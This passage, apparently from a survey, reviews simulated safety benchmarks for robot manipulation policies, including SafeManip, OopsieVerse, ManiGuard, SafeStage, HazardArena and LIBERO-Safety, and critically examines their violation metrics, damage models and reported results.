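| Rollouts per policy | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| Rollouts with at least one violation | 29–42% | 3–27% |
| Applicable rules broken by policies | 6.6% | 0.8% |
| Applicable rules broken in human demonstrations | 0.73% | 0.10% |
| Correlation of success rate with violation rate | +0.40 | −0.99 |

For every policy on both benchmarks, failed rollouts had about 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per event as successful ones. Violations can cause failures. For example, a robot that drops the bottle it was supposed to deliver breaks a rule and loses the object it needs to finish the task. The difference therefore doesn't show that a policy handles objects more carelessly when it is about to fail.

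Successful rollouts still had between 0.007 and 0.041 violations per event. The upper figure, about one violation in 24 events, is a lot in a RoboCasa365 kitchen, where the average rollout contains between 8 and 19 unwanted contacts, depending on the policy. RLDX-1 had the largest share of safe successes in RoboCasa365.

More successful policies had clearly fewer violations on LIBERO but slightly more on RoboCasa365. The LIBERO comparison includes only seven policies, so a single outlier could produce a correlation that strong, and OpenVLA, which collided far more often than the others, may be one. The RoboCasa365 comparison includes only five policies, and its result could easily be chance.

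Comparing versions of one model gives a clearer result. GR00T N1.5's success rate about tripled, from 17.8% of rollouts with the least effective of three training methods to 54.7% with the most effective, but its violations per event stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. The most successful version still broke a rule in 35.5% of rollouts.

Asking a policy to be careful didn't help much either. In an exploratory test, a long prompt listing the safety rules lowered the violation rate of a GR00T N1.5 model from 71.8% to 65.1%, but its success rate fell from 43.9% to 6.9%. A shorter prompt lowered the violation rate to 69.4% and the success rate to 26.4%. These figures come from the first version of the paper and can't be compared with the current results, in which the same model has a much lower violation rate and a higher success rate.

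### Contact, contamination and long tasks

Collisions and contamination are the most common violations on RoboCasa365, and they tend to recur within a rollout. In most categories, a robot that breaks a rule during a rollout breaks it only once, but it breaks a collision rule 3.1 to 4.5 times on average and a contamination rule 2.6 to 3.2 times.

The simulator partly accounts for the contamination figures. RoboCasa has no action for washing a gripper, so a contaminated robot stays contaminated, and each later long touch of something clean can add a violation. Many tasks also start with raw food touching boards, plates or counters. A policy that exactly copied the human demonstrator would reproduce the contamination.

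For this reason, Huang and colleagues attribute contamination to the benchmark rather than the policy. It is still one of the eight categories, but they leave it out of the rules on starting an action to avoid counting the same hazard twice. To test hygiene fairly, a benchmark would need a sink that cleans the gripper and tasks the robot can finish without spreading raw food.

Release stability comes up less often, with 1.5 to 2.2 events per rollout, and its violation rate is moderate. Huang and colleagues reviewed recordings for the paper's first version and found robots releasing objects too early, missing the target and leaving objects close to an edge.

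The share of RoboCasa365 rollouts with a violation rises from 12% on single-skill tasks to 60% on the longest ones. Longer tasks contain more contacts, placements and doors, so even a robot with a constant risk per event would break more rules on them. Unsafe time per event falls as tasks get longer, because the number of events grows faster than the unsafe time.

In plating and serving tasks, successful rollouts spend a larger share of their time in violation than rollouts overall. Huang and colleagues conclude that the robot reaches the goal through unsafe contact. They may be right, but a simpler explanation is that a robot that fails before it reaches the plates has little opportunity to touch them unsafely.

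### Checking the monitors

Huang and colleagues ran their monitor on human demonstrations to check that it didn't report violations where nothing went wrong, which would make every policy look dangerous. As the table above shows, the demonstrations broke about a ninth as many of the applicable rules as the policies did on RoboCasa365, and an eighth as many on LIBERO. Most of the violations in the demonstrations were unwanted contacts, which is plausible because operators do bump into furniture.

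A human reviewer then checked all 81 violations the monitor found in the demonstrations, along with 19 cases in which it found none, and agreed with the monitor every time. This is good evidence that the monitor rarely reports false violations in competent behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the monitor rarely misses violations, because 19 correct verdicts are compatible with a missed violation in up to about 15% of the cases in which it reports none. The reviewer could also see the monitor's verdict and its timeline of facts next to the video, which makes agreement more likely.

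Huang and colleagues also varied seven of the numerical thresholds one at a time. Changing six of them did not alter any verdicts. The seventh limits how long an unwanted contact may last, and doubling it from 20 to 40 frames lowered agreement with the reviewer to 75%. But all these checks used demonstrations by people who knew how to do the task. A clumsy policy probably comes close to the limits much more often, so the same changes could matter more for the published results.

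### Verdicts, windows and pooled risks

SafeManip gives only yes-or-no verdicts, so it has no equivalent of SafeVLA-Bench's severity index. Its collision rule doesn't account for force, so it flags a long, gentle touch but misses a short, hard blow.

The two benchmarks therefore catch almost opposite kinds of contact. Most of the force violations in SafeVLA-Bench were too brief to break SafeManip's rule, however hard the contact was. Satisfying both sets of rules is a more useful assurance than satisfying either alone, because the robot would have avoided both hard blows and long unwanted contact.

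Many of the time windows are also a matter of judgement. The five-frame window for a grasp is well founded because noise in the recordings lasted one or two frames and real stable periods lasted at least seven. Contact durations have no such gap. Huang and colleagues set the 20-frame limit at the 90th percentile of measured durations, so about a tenth of those contacts exceed it. A stricter limit of half a second could produce more violations in the same rollouts.

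Six of the 20 rules never apply on LIBERO, because its scenes contain no tap, push button or raw food. The share of rollouts with a violation counts a rule that never applies the same as a rule that was followed, so LIBERO's lower figure comes partly from having fewer hazards. The rate per event avoids this, since a rule without events adds nothing to the numerator or denominator.

The overall rate per event barely reflects changes in categories with few events, because it adds up the violations and events from all the rules before dividing. In the three versions of GR00T N1.5, collisions and the rules on starting an action account for 88% of all events. If the violation rate in every other category doubled from 0.04 to 0.08, the overall rate would rise by less than 0.005, which is smaller than the difference between the three versions.

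With training on the target tasks, grasp violations fell from 0.044 to 0.025 per grasp, while containment violations rose from 0.038 to 0.082 per transfer. The model got better at holding objects but worse at getting them into the right container, and the overall rate barely changed. Separate rates for each category show both changes, but some categories have up to a thousand times fewer events than others, so their rates are much less precise.

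## Estimating damage to objects: OopsieVerse

SafeVLA-Bench applies the same 200 N limit to a wine glass and a cabinet door, and SafeManip does not measure force at all. Whether a contact breaks something depends on what the robot hits as well as how hard. In *OopsieVerse*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) therefore give every object they track, and the robot itself, a health value that starts at 100 and falls towards 0 as force, heat or water damages it. They tested NVIDIA's GR00T on eight household tasks. On average, it completed 60% of its rollouts, but only 11% without any damage.

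The health values come from DamageSim, software that runs alongside an existing simulator and reads its forces, temperatures and liquids. DamageSim leaves the simulated physics unchanged, so a glass with a health of 0 does not shatter, and the robot can still put it on the shelf and pass the success check. DamageSim is accompanied by a set of tasks called OopsieBench.

### From contact force to lost health

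A blow changes an object's motion suddenly, while steady pressure, such as a tight grip, may not move it at all. DamageSim distinguishes the two by comparing each contact force with the object's acceleration. The part of the force along the acceleration counts as impact, and the part at right angles to it counts as pressure. For a contact force $\mathbf{f}_k$ and an acceleration in the direction $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$, the two parts are

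$$\mathbf{f}_{\parallel,k}=(\mathbf{f}_k\cdot\hat{\mathbf{a}})\,\hat{\mathbf{a}}\qquad\qquad \mathbf{f}_{\perp,k}=\mathbf{f}_k-\mathbf{f}_{\parallel,k}$$

The software adds the sizes of these parts over all contacts to get the totals $F_\parallel$ and $F_\perp$. If two fingers squeeze an egg from opposite sides with 10 N each, the total is therefore 20 N, even though the two forces cancel.

The load $L$ is a weighted sum of the totals, and the damage $d$ at each step depends on how far the load exceeds a threshold $E$:

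$$L=\alpha F_\parallel+\beta F_\perp\qquad\qquad d=\Lambda\,\max(0,\ L-E)$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how sensitive the object is to impact and to pressure, and $\Lambda$ sets how fast it loses health above the threshold.

Suppose an object has a threshold of 50 and a rate of 0.2. Loads below 50 do no damage, however long they last. A load of 60 removes 0.2 × (60 − 50) = 2 health points per step, so three steps reduce the object's health from 100 to 94. For most of their trained policies, Balaji and colleagues require every object to stay above 95, so this rollout is unsafe even if the robot finishes the task.

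This correctly ranks a hard blow as more damaging than a prolonged light touch, which a cumulative cost does not. With the published values for a coffee cup, a 20 N touch removes no health even after 50 steps, while a one-step blow of 200 N along the acceleration removes 50 points.

DamageSim tracks each rigid part of an object separately, such as a microwave's door and body, and gives the whole object the health of its worst part. One broken part can make the whole object useless, and an average would hide that. An otherwise undamaged robot with 20 parts and a destroyed wrist would have an average health of 95. But damage to a healthier part doesn't show until that part becomes the worst one. If the microwave's door is at 40, its undamaged body can lose up to 60 points before the microwave's health changes.

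### Heat and water

Heat and cold damage objects in much the same way. Each object tolerates a range of temperatures, and at every step it loses health in proportion to how far its temperature is outside that range. A laptop tolerates up to 50 degrees and loses 0.1 points per step for each degree above that, so at 60 degrees it loses 1 point per step.

For water, DamageSim counts the simulated liquid particles that touch an object. The laptop takes no damage from up to 20 particles and loses 5 health points per step for each one above that. With 24 particles on it, its health drops from 100 to 0 in five steps.

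Both models run only in OmniGibson, the simulator behind BEHAVIOR-1K, because they need its temperature and liquid data. A robot that rests its hand on a lit burner in RoboCasa loses no health from the heat. OmniGibson also stores only one temperature per object, so DamageSim uses the same temperature for a hot pan and its cool handle.

### Thirty-two tasks with a shortcut

OopsieBench has 21 task designs. Some exist in both simulators, for a total of 32 tasks, with 17 in OmniGibson and 15 in RoboCasa. Balaji and colleagues first state that every task has a damaging shortcut and a harmless route, but in their detailed description they claim this only for most tasks.

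In one task, the robot has to push aside either glass bottles or a box of crackers to fit a cereal box onto a crowded shelf. A collision rate would count both collisions the same way. In other tasks, the robot pours water next to a laptop, adds wood to a burning fireplace, or puts down a plate that it could instead drop.

The online catalogue, UT Austin's *OopsieBench*, lists 29 tasks and links to an unsafe and a safe recording for 26 of them. The safe recordings show that those tasks can be done without damage. SafeVLA-Bench has no such evidence for the tasks on which most successful runs broke a rule.

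### GR00T on eight tasks

Balaji and colleagues ran GR00T without training it further on these tasks. Here a safe success means no damage, which is stricter than the limit of 95. The unsafe shares in the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Task | Simulator | Success rate | Safe-success rate | Unsafe share of successes | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attach a camera to a tripod | OmniGibson | 8% | 4% | 50% | 71.3 |
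| Open a microwave door | OmniGibson | 92% | 4% | 96% | 33.6 |
| Pick up a scrubbing brush | OmniGibson | 28% | 8% | 71% | 85.0 |
| Ignite wood | OmniGibson | 60% | 0% | 100% | 8.0 |
| Open a single door | RoboCasa | 92% | 32% | 65% | 50.7 |
| Turn on a microwave | RoboCasa | 92% | 12% | 87% | 41.5 |
| Move an item from counter to microwave | RoboCasa | 20% | 20% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Turn on a stove | RoboCasa | 88% | 8% | 91% | 0.2 |

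The paper reports 30 rollouts per task, but every percentage is a multiple of 4, which suggests 25. A rate of 4% would then be a single rollout. Even so, on the tasks that GR00T usually completed, the gap between success and safe success is far too large to be chance.

The average health of 0.2192 published for the stove is probably a misprint. If 8% of rollouts had no damage, their health stayed at 100, so the average over all rollouts must be at least 8. The figure may be a fraction of 1, which would make it 21.9 on the scale used for the other tasks.

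GR00T did a great deal of damage when moving an item to the microwave, all of it in failed rollouts. Every success was safe, but health averaged only 29.3 across all rollouts. If the successful fifth stayed at 100, the failed ones averaged about 12. A developer who looked only at successes would miss this damage, and the task would look like the safest one.

UT Austin's catalogue also describes the single door in RoboCasa as a microwave door. GR00T therefore did roughly the same task in both simulators and succeeded equally often, but its safe-success rate was 4% in OmniGibson and 32% in RoboCasa. The kitchens and physics engines differ, so we can't tell whether the policy was rougher in OmniGibson or the same push reduced objects' health more there.

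Balaji and colleagues also tested π0 on the four RoboCasa tasks. It completed 17.5% of its rollouts, none of them safely, while GR00T completed 73% of its rollouts and 18% safely.

### Showing people the damage

The health values can also guide the people who record demonstrations. Balaji and colleagues had operators steer the robot through five tasks. In half of the recordings, the operators saw a health bar for each object, and DamageSim could also tint damaged objects red. The bars help most when damage happens out of view, such as when a bottle falls behind furniture.

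The paper claims that this feedback made the demonstrations significantly safer, but it doesn't report how many operators took part or how much health the objects lost with and without the feedback. The number of recordings is also unclear, because the detailed table adds up to 360, while the main text gives 90 in one place and 450 in another.

The evidence is indirect and comes from policies trained on the recordings. For each task, Balaji and colleagues trained five versions of a policy on different selections of the data and tested each in 30 rollouts. The first version used only recordings made with health bars, the second used only those made without, and the third used all of them. The fourth used all recordings except those in which any object's health fell below 95, and the fifth used all recordings but left out the moments just before damage.

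On all five tasks, the versions that used health information completed more rollouts safely, with little loss of overall success. When wiping a countertop, the policy trained on all the data succeeded every time, but only 35% of its rollouts were safe. These results show that imitation learning learns the difference between careful and careless demonstrations, but not that the health values are accurate, because DamageSim both selected the training data and scored the policies.

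### Training with a damage penalty

In reinforcement learning, the damage can serve as a penalty. At each step, the policy receives the task reward minus a weight $w$ times the health lost. (The same quantity could be the cost in the kind of budget that SafeVLA sets.) Balaji and colleagues tried the penalty on three tasks:

- **Placing a plate:** A policy that learned from scratch with only the task reward dropped the plate, since that was the fastest way to bring it closer to the target. Almost none of its rollouts were safe successes. With the penalty, it put the plate down gently and reached over 80%.
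- **Moving a cup of water:** The original policy succeeded every time, but only 20% of its rollouts were safe. Further training with the penalty raised this to 100%.
- **Shelving the cereal box:** Safe successes rose from 13% to 33%. If this test also used 30 rollouts, that is a rise from four to ten, which could still be chance.

The plate is the clearest case, because training on the reward led the robot to drop it. BEHAVIOR-1K's modified scores could also have withheld credit for a dropped plate, but a penalty that grows with the damage gives the policy a lower reward for the worse of two bad landings.

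### Forty trials on a real arm

Balaji and colleagues then tested two sets of policies on a real Franka Panda arm, without further training, in the cereal box and water tasks. One set had learned from recordings made without health bars, and the other from recordings in which no object's health fell below 95. They ran each policy ten times per task. Real objects have no health values, so they judged safety by visible signs such as a toppled bottle or water on the laptop.

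The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Outcome | Without health information | Filtered by health |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 1 | 13 |
| Unsafe success | 13 | 2 |
| Safe failure | 4 | 4 |
| Unsafe failure | 2 | 1 |

Unsafe behaviour fell from 15 of 20 trials to 3, while successes rose from 14 to 15. The drop in unsafe behaviour is 60 percentage points, or 80% in relative terms, though the paper calls it a 60% reduction. Balaji and colleagues report on the project page that the filtered policy poured further from the laptop and made room on the shelf by pushing the cracker box instead of the bottles.

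This is the best evidence in the paper, because the judgement of safety no longer depends on DamageSim. The difference is so large that chance is an unlikely explanation, even with only 20 trials per method. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the filtering, because the filtered set could also include recordings made with health bars. The policies also received the objects' positions directly, so the trials don't test whether a robot that relies on cameras would be as safe.

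### Thresholds set by hand

The mechanical damage depends on four numbers per object, which Balaji and colleagues set by hand. The table shows some of their values.

| Object | Weight of impact, α | Weight of pressure, β | Threshold, E | Rate, Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1 | 1 | 30 | 0.1 |
| Wine glass | 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 |
| Beer bottle | 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 |
| Wine bottle | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
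| Plate | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 10 |
| Coffee cup | 1 | 0.5 | 150 | 1 |
| Robot | 0.01 | 1 | 70 | 0.2 |

A wine glass loses all its health in one step if the load is one unit above 15. Eight of the 18 listed objects have this rate of 100, so their health is in practice either full or zero. That is reasonable for glass, which doesn't wear out gradually. It is less clear why a beer bottle should be as fragile as a wine glass and break at less than a third of the load that breaks a wine bottle.

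An egg has no entry, although lifting one is among the five demonstration tasks. If it has the default values, a load of 40 would have to last 100 steps to destroy it. The default values overstate how much force delicate food in general can withstand. *Learning Force-Regulated Robotic Manipulation with a Low-Cost Tactile-Force-Controlled Gripper* (2026) reports workable grip forces, measured on real objects, of 0.9 to 1.8 N for a potato chip and 0.5 to 7 N for a cherry tomato. Two fingers pressing on the tomato with 10 N each would produce a load of only 20, so with the default values the tomato would stay at 100.

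The split between impact and pressure can also make damage estimates misleading. Suppose two fingers hold a wine glass with 12 N each. When the robot lifts the glass, the squeeze is perpendicular to the acceleration, so the load is about 0.5 × 24, or 12, which is safe. When the robot starts moving the glass sideways, along the line between the fingers, the same squeeze counts as impact. The load rises to 24 and the glass loses all its health, although the grip hasn't changed.

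OopsieVerse weights impacts on the robot itself so lightly that a 1,000 N impact along the robot's acceleration adds only 10 to the load. A robot could therefore hit a wall hard and keep a health of 100.

The rates apply per step, so health, like cumulative cost, depends on step length. A rate that suits one simulator may need changing for another, both because the step length may differ and because their engines compute contact forces differently.

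Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that their models are approximate and need manual annotation, which they hope language models can take over. They want a signal that separates careful from careless behaviour, which doesn't require exact numbers. A common scale lets one penalty cover both a cracked plate and a wet laptop. But a health of 60 doesn't mean that a real plate would be 40% damaged or have a 40% chance of breaking.

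### Predicted and real breakage

The paper reports no test comparing predicted damage with real breakage. Balaji and colleagues argue that their results show the approximations are good enough, but the trials on the real arm recorded spills and toppled objects, not the force at which anything broke.

Such tests are rare for other simulators too. In *RFW-S* (2026), a real arm repeated two simulated grasps of tofu. The grasp that crushed the tofu in simulation also broke the real tofu, and the gentle one left it visibly intact. This is encouraging, but the two grasps were too different to show exactly where the tofu breaks. *SceneAgent* (2026), which simulates tearing paper and shattering jars, uses engineering estimates of material strength and leaves comparison with measured breaking forces to future work.

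In *ManiPhysicsBench*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) criticize OopsieVerse for basing its damage criteria on manual annotation rather than material properties, and for ignoring where the robot grasps an object. Their alternative records the position, direction and force of each grasp during a rollout. Afterwards, a physics solver simulates pressing on a detailed model of the object at the same points to find the smallest force that would crack or permanently deform it. The grasp counts as damaging if the recorded force was higher.

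The material data come from published measurements. Park and colleagues checked their eggshell model against breaking tests on half-shells that they had not used to fit it, and its predictions were within 8% to 21% of the measured loads. OopsieVerse has no comparable check for any object.

The results support the same conclusion as those for GR00T. Ten policies in SimplerEnv, which simulates existing real-robot set-ups, succeeded in 48.3% of rollouts with the more delicate objects, but succeeded without damage in only 13.5%. With eggs, the rates were 45.0% and 0.8%. The policies mostly closed the gripper almost fully whatever the object, probably because standard training data label the gripper only as open or closed.

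Whether a grasp damages an object can depend as much on where the robot grips it as on how hard. On LIBERO, π0 left a small plastic portion cup intact in 85.7% of its successes. Park and colleagues attribute this to a damage threshold that varies strongly over the cup's surface. OopsieVerse would apply the same threshold to the whole cup.

However, the more detailed method covers fewer kinds of damage. It assesses only squeezing between two fingers, so it counts a dropped egg as intact, and it doesn't model heat or water. Park and colleagues haven't tested its predictions on a physical robot either. Both methods still lack a simple experiment in which researchers break a few dozen eggs and glasses with a force-sensing gripper and compare the forces with the thresholds.

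## Separating careful robots from inactive ones: ManiGuard and SafeStage

A low violation rate can mean that a robot's policy is careful or that it is too clumsy to reach the hazard. An arm that stays still above the counter breaks no eggs, and neither does an arm that reaches for the eggs and misses, so both have a violation rate of 0%. A clumsy policy may become dangerous as soon as it learns to grasp things.

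Two recent benchmarks use different metrics to separate careful robots from inactive ones. ManiGuard (Peng et al., August 2026) adds a violation rate that covers only rollouts in which the robot touched something relevant. SafeStage (Luo et al., September 2026) ranks policies by their safe-success rate, which is zero for a robot that does nothing.

### The engaged violation rate

In ManiGuard, a rollout counts as engaged once any part of the arm touches an object that matters to the task. Peng and colleagues call the other rollouts vacuously safe and report them separately. The engaged violation rate is the share of engaged rollouts that contain a violation.

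Suppose a policy commits a violation in 10 of 100 rollouts, which is a violation rate of 10%. If the arm touched a relevant object in only 40 rollouts, and all 10 violations occurred in those, the engaged violation rate is 10/40, or 25%. Of the 90 rollouts without a violation, 60 are vacuously safe, and in only 30 did the robot touch the objects without breaking a rule. The two rates are related by

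$$\text{violation rate}=\text{engagement rate}\times\text{engaged violation rate}$$

In the example, 40% × 25% gives 10%. A policy can lower its violation rate by handling objects more safely or by touching them less often, and the formula separates these two causes.

Automaton monitors check the safety rules, as in SafeManip, and a robot that does nothing doesn't violate them. For example, one rule requires a jar to stay on the table until the robot closes it, but doesn't require the robot to close it.

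### ManiGuard's tasks and results

ManiGuard has 200 simulated tasks in six families, all for a single Franka arm. The last column gives the range of safe-success rates for the four policies that Peng and colleagues trained on the benchmark.

| Family | Tasks | What the robot does | Main safety rule | Safe-success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter | 55 | Takes an item out of crowded tableware | Topple, drop and spill nothing | 27–81% |
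| Cabinet | 35 | Opens a drawer and puts an object in it | Topple and drop nothing | 0–2% |
| Lid | 30 | Caps a container and moves it | Leave it on the table until the lid is on | 0–10% |
| Stack | 28 | Takes an item out of a stack | Topple and drop nothing | 0–20% |
| Jar | 26 | Closes a jar and moves it | Leave it on the table until it is closed | 0–27% |
| Dusty | 26 | Wipes a container and pours food into it | Never touch or drop the food | 0–1% |

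Each policy attempts the standard version of every task three times, for a total of 600 rollouts per policy. The next table shows the results before and after training. The column without Clutter is calculated from the published counts.

| Policy | Engagement rate | Violation rate | Engaged violation rate | Engaged violation rate without Clutter | Safe-success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, untrained | 41.3% | 22.3% | 54.0% | 61.5% | 0.3% |
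| π0, untrained | 56.3% | 16.7% | 29.6% | 51.3% | 0.2% |
| SmolVLA, untrained | 33.0% | 16.8% | 51.2% | 61.2% | 0% |
| π0.5, trained | 83.7% | 17.5% | 20.9% | 29.4% | 29.8% |
| π0, trained | 95.8% | 23.8% | 24.9% | 34.9% | 27.0% |
| GR00T N1.6, trained | 87.0% | 28.0% | 32.2% | 45.9% | 15.5% |
| SmolVLA, trained | 88.7% | 37.3% | 42.1% | 57.7% | 7.5% |

The untrained policies avoided violations in 78% to 83% of rollouts, but in half to four fifths of those, the arm never touched a relevant object. In the typical unsafe rollout, the violation came within the first 5% of the time remaining after contact.

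Training raised π0's ordinary violation rate from 16.7% to 23.8% but lowered its engaged rate from 29.6% to 24.9%. The trained policy was safer when it touched things, but its ordinary rate rose because it touched them much more often.

The engaged rate also depends on which tasks the robot engages with. No policy broke a rule in Clutter, even in the roughly 4,000 engaged rollouts across all test conditions. This is surprising, since the policies are clumsy and the tableware is crowded. It suggests that the scenes leave plenty of room or that the rules miss minor accidents, since a dry object counts as toppled only when it tilts more than 45 degrees. After training, SmolVLA engaged far more often in Clutter, which lowered its overall engaged rate from 51% to 42%. Without Clutter, the rate fell only from 61% to 58%.

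Peng and colleagues also test each task with a recoloured target, a reworded instruction, a different layout and a different room. When they moved the objects in the Jar tasks, the trained π0.5 touched a relevant object in only 40 of 78 rollouts, down from 77. Its violation rate across all rollouts fell from 38% to 35%, but its engaged violation rate rose from 39% to 67%. Safe successes fell from 27% of rollouts to none.

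### What the training data changed

The policies learned from 8,000 safe, successful demonstrations generated by a motion planner, 40 for each task. Peng and colleagues report no comparison with policies trained on unfiltered demonstrations, so we can't tell how much of the gain in safe success comes from learning to be safe and how much from learning the task.

Training π0.5 on more demonstrations per task, from 8 up to 40, mainly improved task completion in Clutter, while safe success in Cabinet stayed near zero. The paper suggests that difficult tasks may need demonstrations of near-failures and recoveries, which a set of clean successes lacks.

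Adding safety rules to the instructions improved results for all three policies tested in Jar, but for only one in Stack. With plain-language rules in both training and testing, the share of engaged Jar rollouts without a violation rose by 11 to 13 percentage points. In Stack, the share fell by 8 points for π0.5 and 7 for GR00T, and rose by 2 for SmolVLA.

### From simulation to a real Franka arm

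Peng and colleagues ran the three strongest policies on a physical Franka arm, in Clutter and in a shortened version of Cabinet that ends once the drawer is open. They compared 12 combinations of policy, task family and test condition, with 30 real and 30 simulated rollouts for each. An operator judged the real rollouts, because the monitor needs data that only a simulator provides.

Success rates in simulation correlated closely with those on the real arm (0.91), as did safe-success rates (0.88). The simulator also ranked the three policies correctly by safe success in all four settings. But the correlation for violation rates was only 0.09. Twelve points are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and if Clutter again had no simulated violations, half of the points would share the same simulated value. Still, these results don't support using simulated violation rates to predict how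 often a real robot will cause an accident.

### SafeStage: before, during and after

Luo and colleagues built 97 tasks around specific hazards and sorted them by the earliest point at which the hazard should change the robot's behaviour:

- **Before manipulation (27 tasks):** The starting scene contains the hazard, for instance a smartphone and a can resting on the Rubik's cube that the robot has to fetch. The robot commits a violation if it starts to move the cube before making the stack safe. Grasping the cube is allowed as long as it doesn't disturb the stack.
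- **During manipulation (40 tasks):** The direct route is dangerous, for instance because it takes a dumbbell too close to a pair of glasses.
- **After manipulation (30 tasks):** The robot can meet the goal and still leave a hazard, such as a bottle too close to the edge of a shelf.

Each task has one safety check, which covers only that task's type of hazard. This prevents one early mistake from counting three times, but a rollout that passes may still contain a hazard of another type.

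The table pools the results for Cosmos3, π0.5, DreamZero and GR00T N1.7. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Hazard | Success rate | Safe-success rate | Violation rate | Unsafe share of successes | Unsafe share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30.5% | 3.8% | 91.8% | 87% | 94% |
| During | 34.8% | 17.1% | 67.9% | 51% | 77% |
| After | 35.2% | 5.6% | 52.1% | 84% | 35% |

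The final stage looks like the safest of the three by violation rate, but its safe-success rate is almost as bad as the first stage's. More rollouts fail in the final stage, which lowers the violation rate because a robot that never gets the bottle to the shelf can't leave it too close to the edge.

GR00T had the lowest final-stage violation rate, at 39.3%, but completed only 10.6% of its rollouts across the benchmark. Luo and colleagues suspect that it rarely got as far as placing the object, and a rough calculation supports this. A policy with GR00T's success rate would have a violation rate of about 40% if its successes and failures were unsafe at the average rates of 84% and 35%, so GR00T's frequent failures are enough to explain its low violation rate.

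In the first stage, low success gave no such advantage. Every policy, including GR00T, committed a violation in at least 87% of these rollouts, because they could all start moving the target and that was enough to cause the accident.

Luo and colleagues therefore use the safe-success rate as their main measure. Cosmos3 has the highest rate at 15.1%, followed by π0.5 at 11.4%, DreamZero at about 10.7% and GR00T at 2.2%.

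When the instruction described the specific hazard, safe success fell from 9.8% to 5.9%. The final-stage violation rate also fell, from 52.1% to 45.7%. The policies completed fewer of these tasks, which alone would have lowered the rate to about 47%, though the paper treats the drop as a possible benefit of the warning.

The safety checks seem reliable. Reviewers judged 240 videos without seeing the script's verdicts, unlike the reviewer in SafeManip's check. They agreed with about 96% of the violations the script reported, and the script found 99% of the violations they identified.

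### Matched scenes in HazardArena

Even a capable robot may avoid a hazard by accident. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with pairs of scenes that require the same movements but differ in whether the action is safe. In one pair, the robot has to put a power bank on a tray in the first scene and on a cooktop in the second. If it can do the first and consistently holds back from the second, it has probably responded to the danger.

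They trained four policies on safe scenes only, then ran them on both the safe and unsafe versions. Averaged over six tasks, π0's success rate in the safe scenes rose from 3% early in training to 31% at the end. In the unsafe scenes, where success means causing the harm, it rose from under 1% to 26%, so π0 looked safer early in training only because it could do very little.

A robot that fails a task in an unsafe scene may still have attempted it. Chen and colleagues therefore also record whether the robot approached the object and whether it reached the position just before the harm becomes irreversible. In a task with an electrical outlet, π0 reached that position in 78% of safe and 80% of unsafe rollouts. Many of its failures in the unsafe scene were attempts that failed after reaching that position.

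When the task was microwaving an egg, by contrast, π0 reached the critical position in 35% of safe rollouts but only 11% of unsafe ones. It may have detected the danger, but it had been trained only on the safe version, so unfamiliarity could also explain the drop. VLA-Adapter showed no such drop, reaching the position in 25% of safe rollouts and 27% of unsafe ones.

### Safety inside the success check

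*LIBERO-Safety* takes a simpler approach. Any violation ends the rollout and counts as a failure, so the success rate is already a safe-success rate. Its physical tasks include grasping objects at a safe point, working next to people, and avoiding obstacles on the table or in a person's hand. π0.5 was the best policy overall.

A single score for both success and safety is hard to misuse because reckless and idle robots both score badly, but it doesn't show why a policy failed. In the hardest tasks with hand-held obstacles, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of rollouts, collided in 10.0%, and did neither in the remaining 38.7%. A policy that succeeded equally often but collided every time it failed would get the same score, though it would be far more dangerous. *LIBERO-Safety* reports the collision rate as a supplementary measure, which distinguishes the two policies. Its project page describes robots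 that halted, swung back and forth until time ran out, or picked up the wrong object, all without a collision.

Ending the rollout at the first violation loses more information, because the benchmark can't show whether the robot would have finished the task anyway or how much more damage it would have done. ManiGuard and SafeStage record success and safety separately, so they can report when a robot completes a task unsafely.

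ManiGuard's Cabinet tasks show why the safe-success rate should be reported with the violation rate. The trained π0.5 and SmolVLA both had a safe-success rate of 0%, but π0.5 committed violations in 30% of its rollouts and SmolVLA in 59%.

### Contact, refusal and unfamiliar scenes

Contact is an imperfect sign that a robot has engaged with a task. An arm that brushes a teacup and then stops counts as engaged and safe, which lowers the engaged violation rate. In Clutter, the untrained π0 touched a relevant object in 143 of 165 rollouts but completed no tasks.

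ManiGuard could also miss a violation if a robot toppled the jar by pushing an unrelated object into it, without touching anything relevant. Peng and colleagues found no violation before first contact in their experiments, so this didn't affect their results. HazardArena's critical position is a better measure of how close a robot came to causing harm, but researchers have to define it separately for every task.

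All these measures are also poorly suited to scoring refusal. If someone tells a robot to put a phone on a hot cooktop, the robot should do nothing. A safe-success rate doesn't count this as a success, and ManiGuard's engagement measure would score it the same as failing to reach the phone. SafeStage avoids the problem by including only tasks that have a safe solution, although a robot that stops to ask for help still scores zero.

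*LIBERO-Safety* tests refusal separately by showing a model a scene and a dangerous instruction and asking whether the action is safe. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of openly malicious instructions but only 20% of the subtlest ones. However, a model that refused everything would score 100% on this test. Adding matched safe instructions, as in HazardArena, would expose such a model.

Finally, a newly built hazard scene may be difficult because it is new. The policies tested in SafeStage had never trained on its tasks, so some of their accidents may come from poor control in an unfamiliar setting rather than from ignoring the hazard. In *LIBERO-Safety*, rearranging the objects raised π0.5's collision rate from 2.7% to 6.3%, although the task and the safety rules stayed the same. Training on the benchmark reduces this problem, but a policy may then memorise a safe path without learning what makes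 it safe. In a small test for memorisation in *LIBERO-Safety*, π0.5 took a direct path once the obstacles were gone instead of repeating the detour from its training. Benchmarks could also add a harmless version of each new scene, with the phone and the can beside the Rubik's cube instead of on top of it. A policy that knocks them over there too has a control problem, whether or not it recognises the hazard.

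## Whether a real robot could do it: motion quality and penetration depth

The safety scores covered so far do not measure whether a real robot could perform the simulated motion. A robot can earn a safe success even if its hand shakes at every step or its fingertip is inside the jar it is holding. Motion-quality metrics can reveal the first problem by measuring how smoothly and directly a robot moves, and penetration depth can reveal the second by measuring how far a robot hand sinks into an object. Both are easy to compute from a recorded rollout, but it is much harder to show that they predict what happens on a real robot.

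### Jerk, path length, slips and collisions

*RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) scores how a robot moves as well as whether it succeeds. The benchmark has eight simulated tasks for two-armed robots, such as packing a box, and more than 3,000 demonstrations by people who steered the robot in virtual reality.

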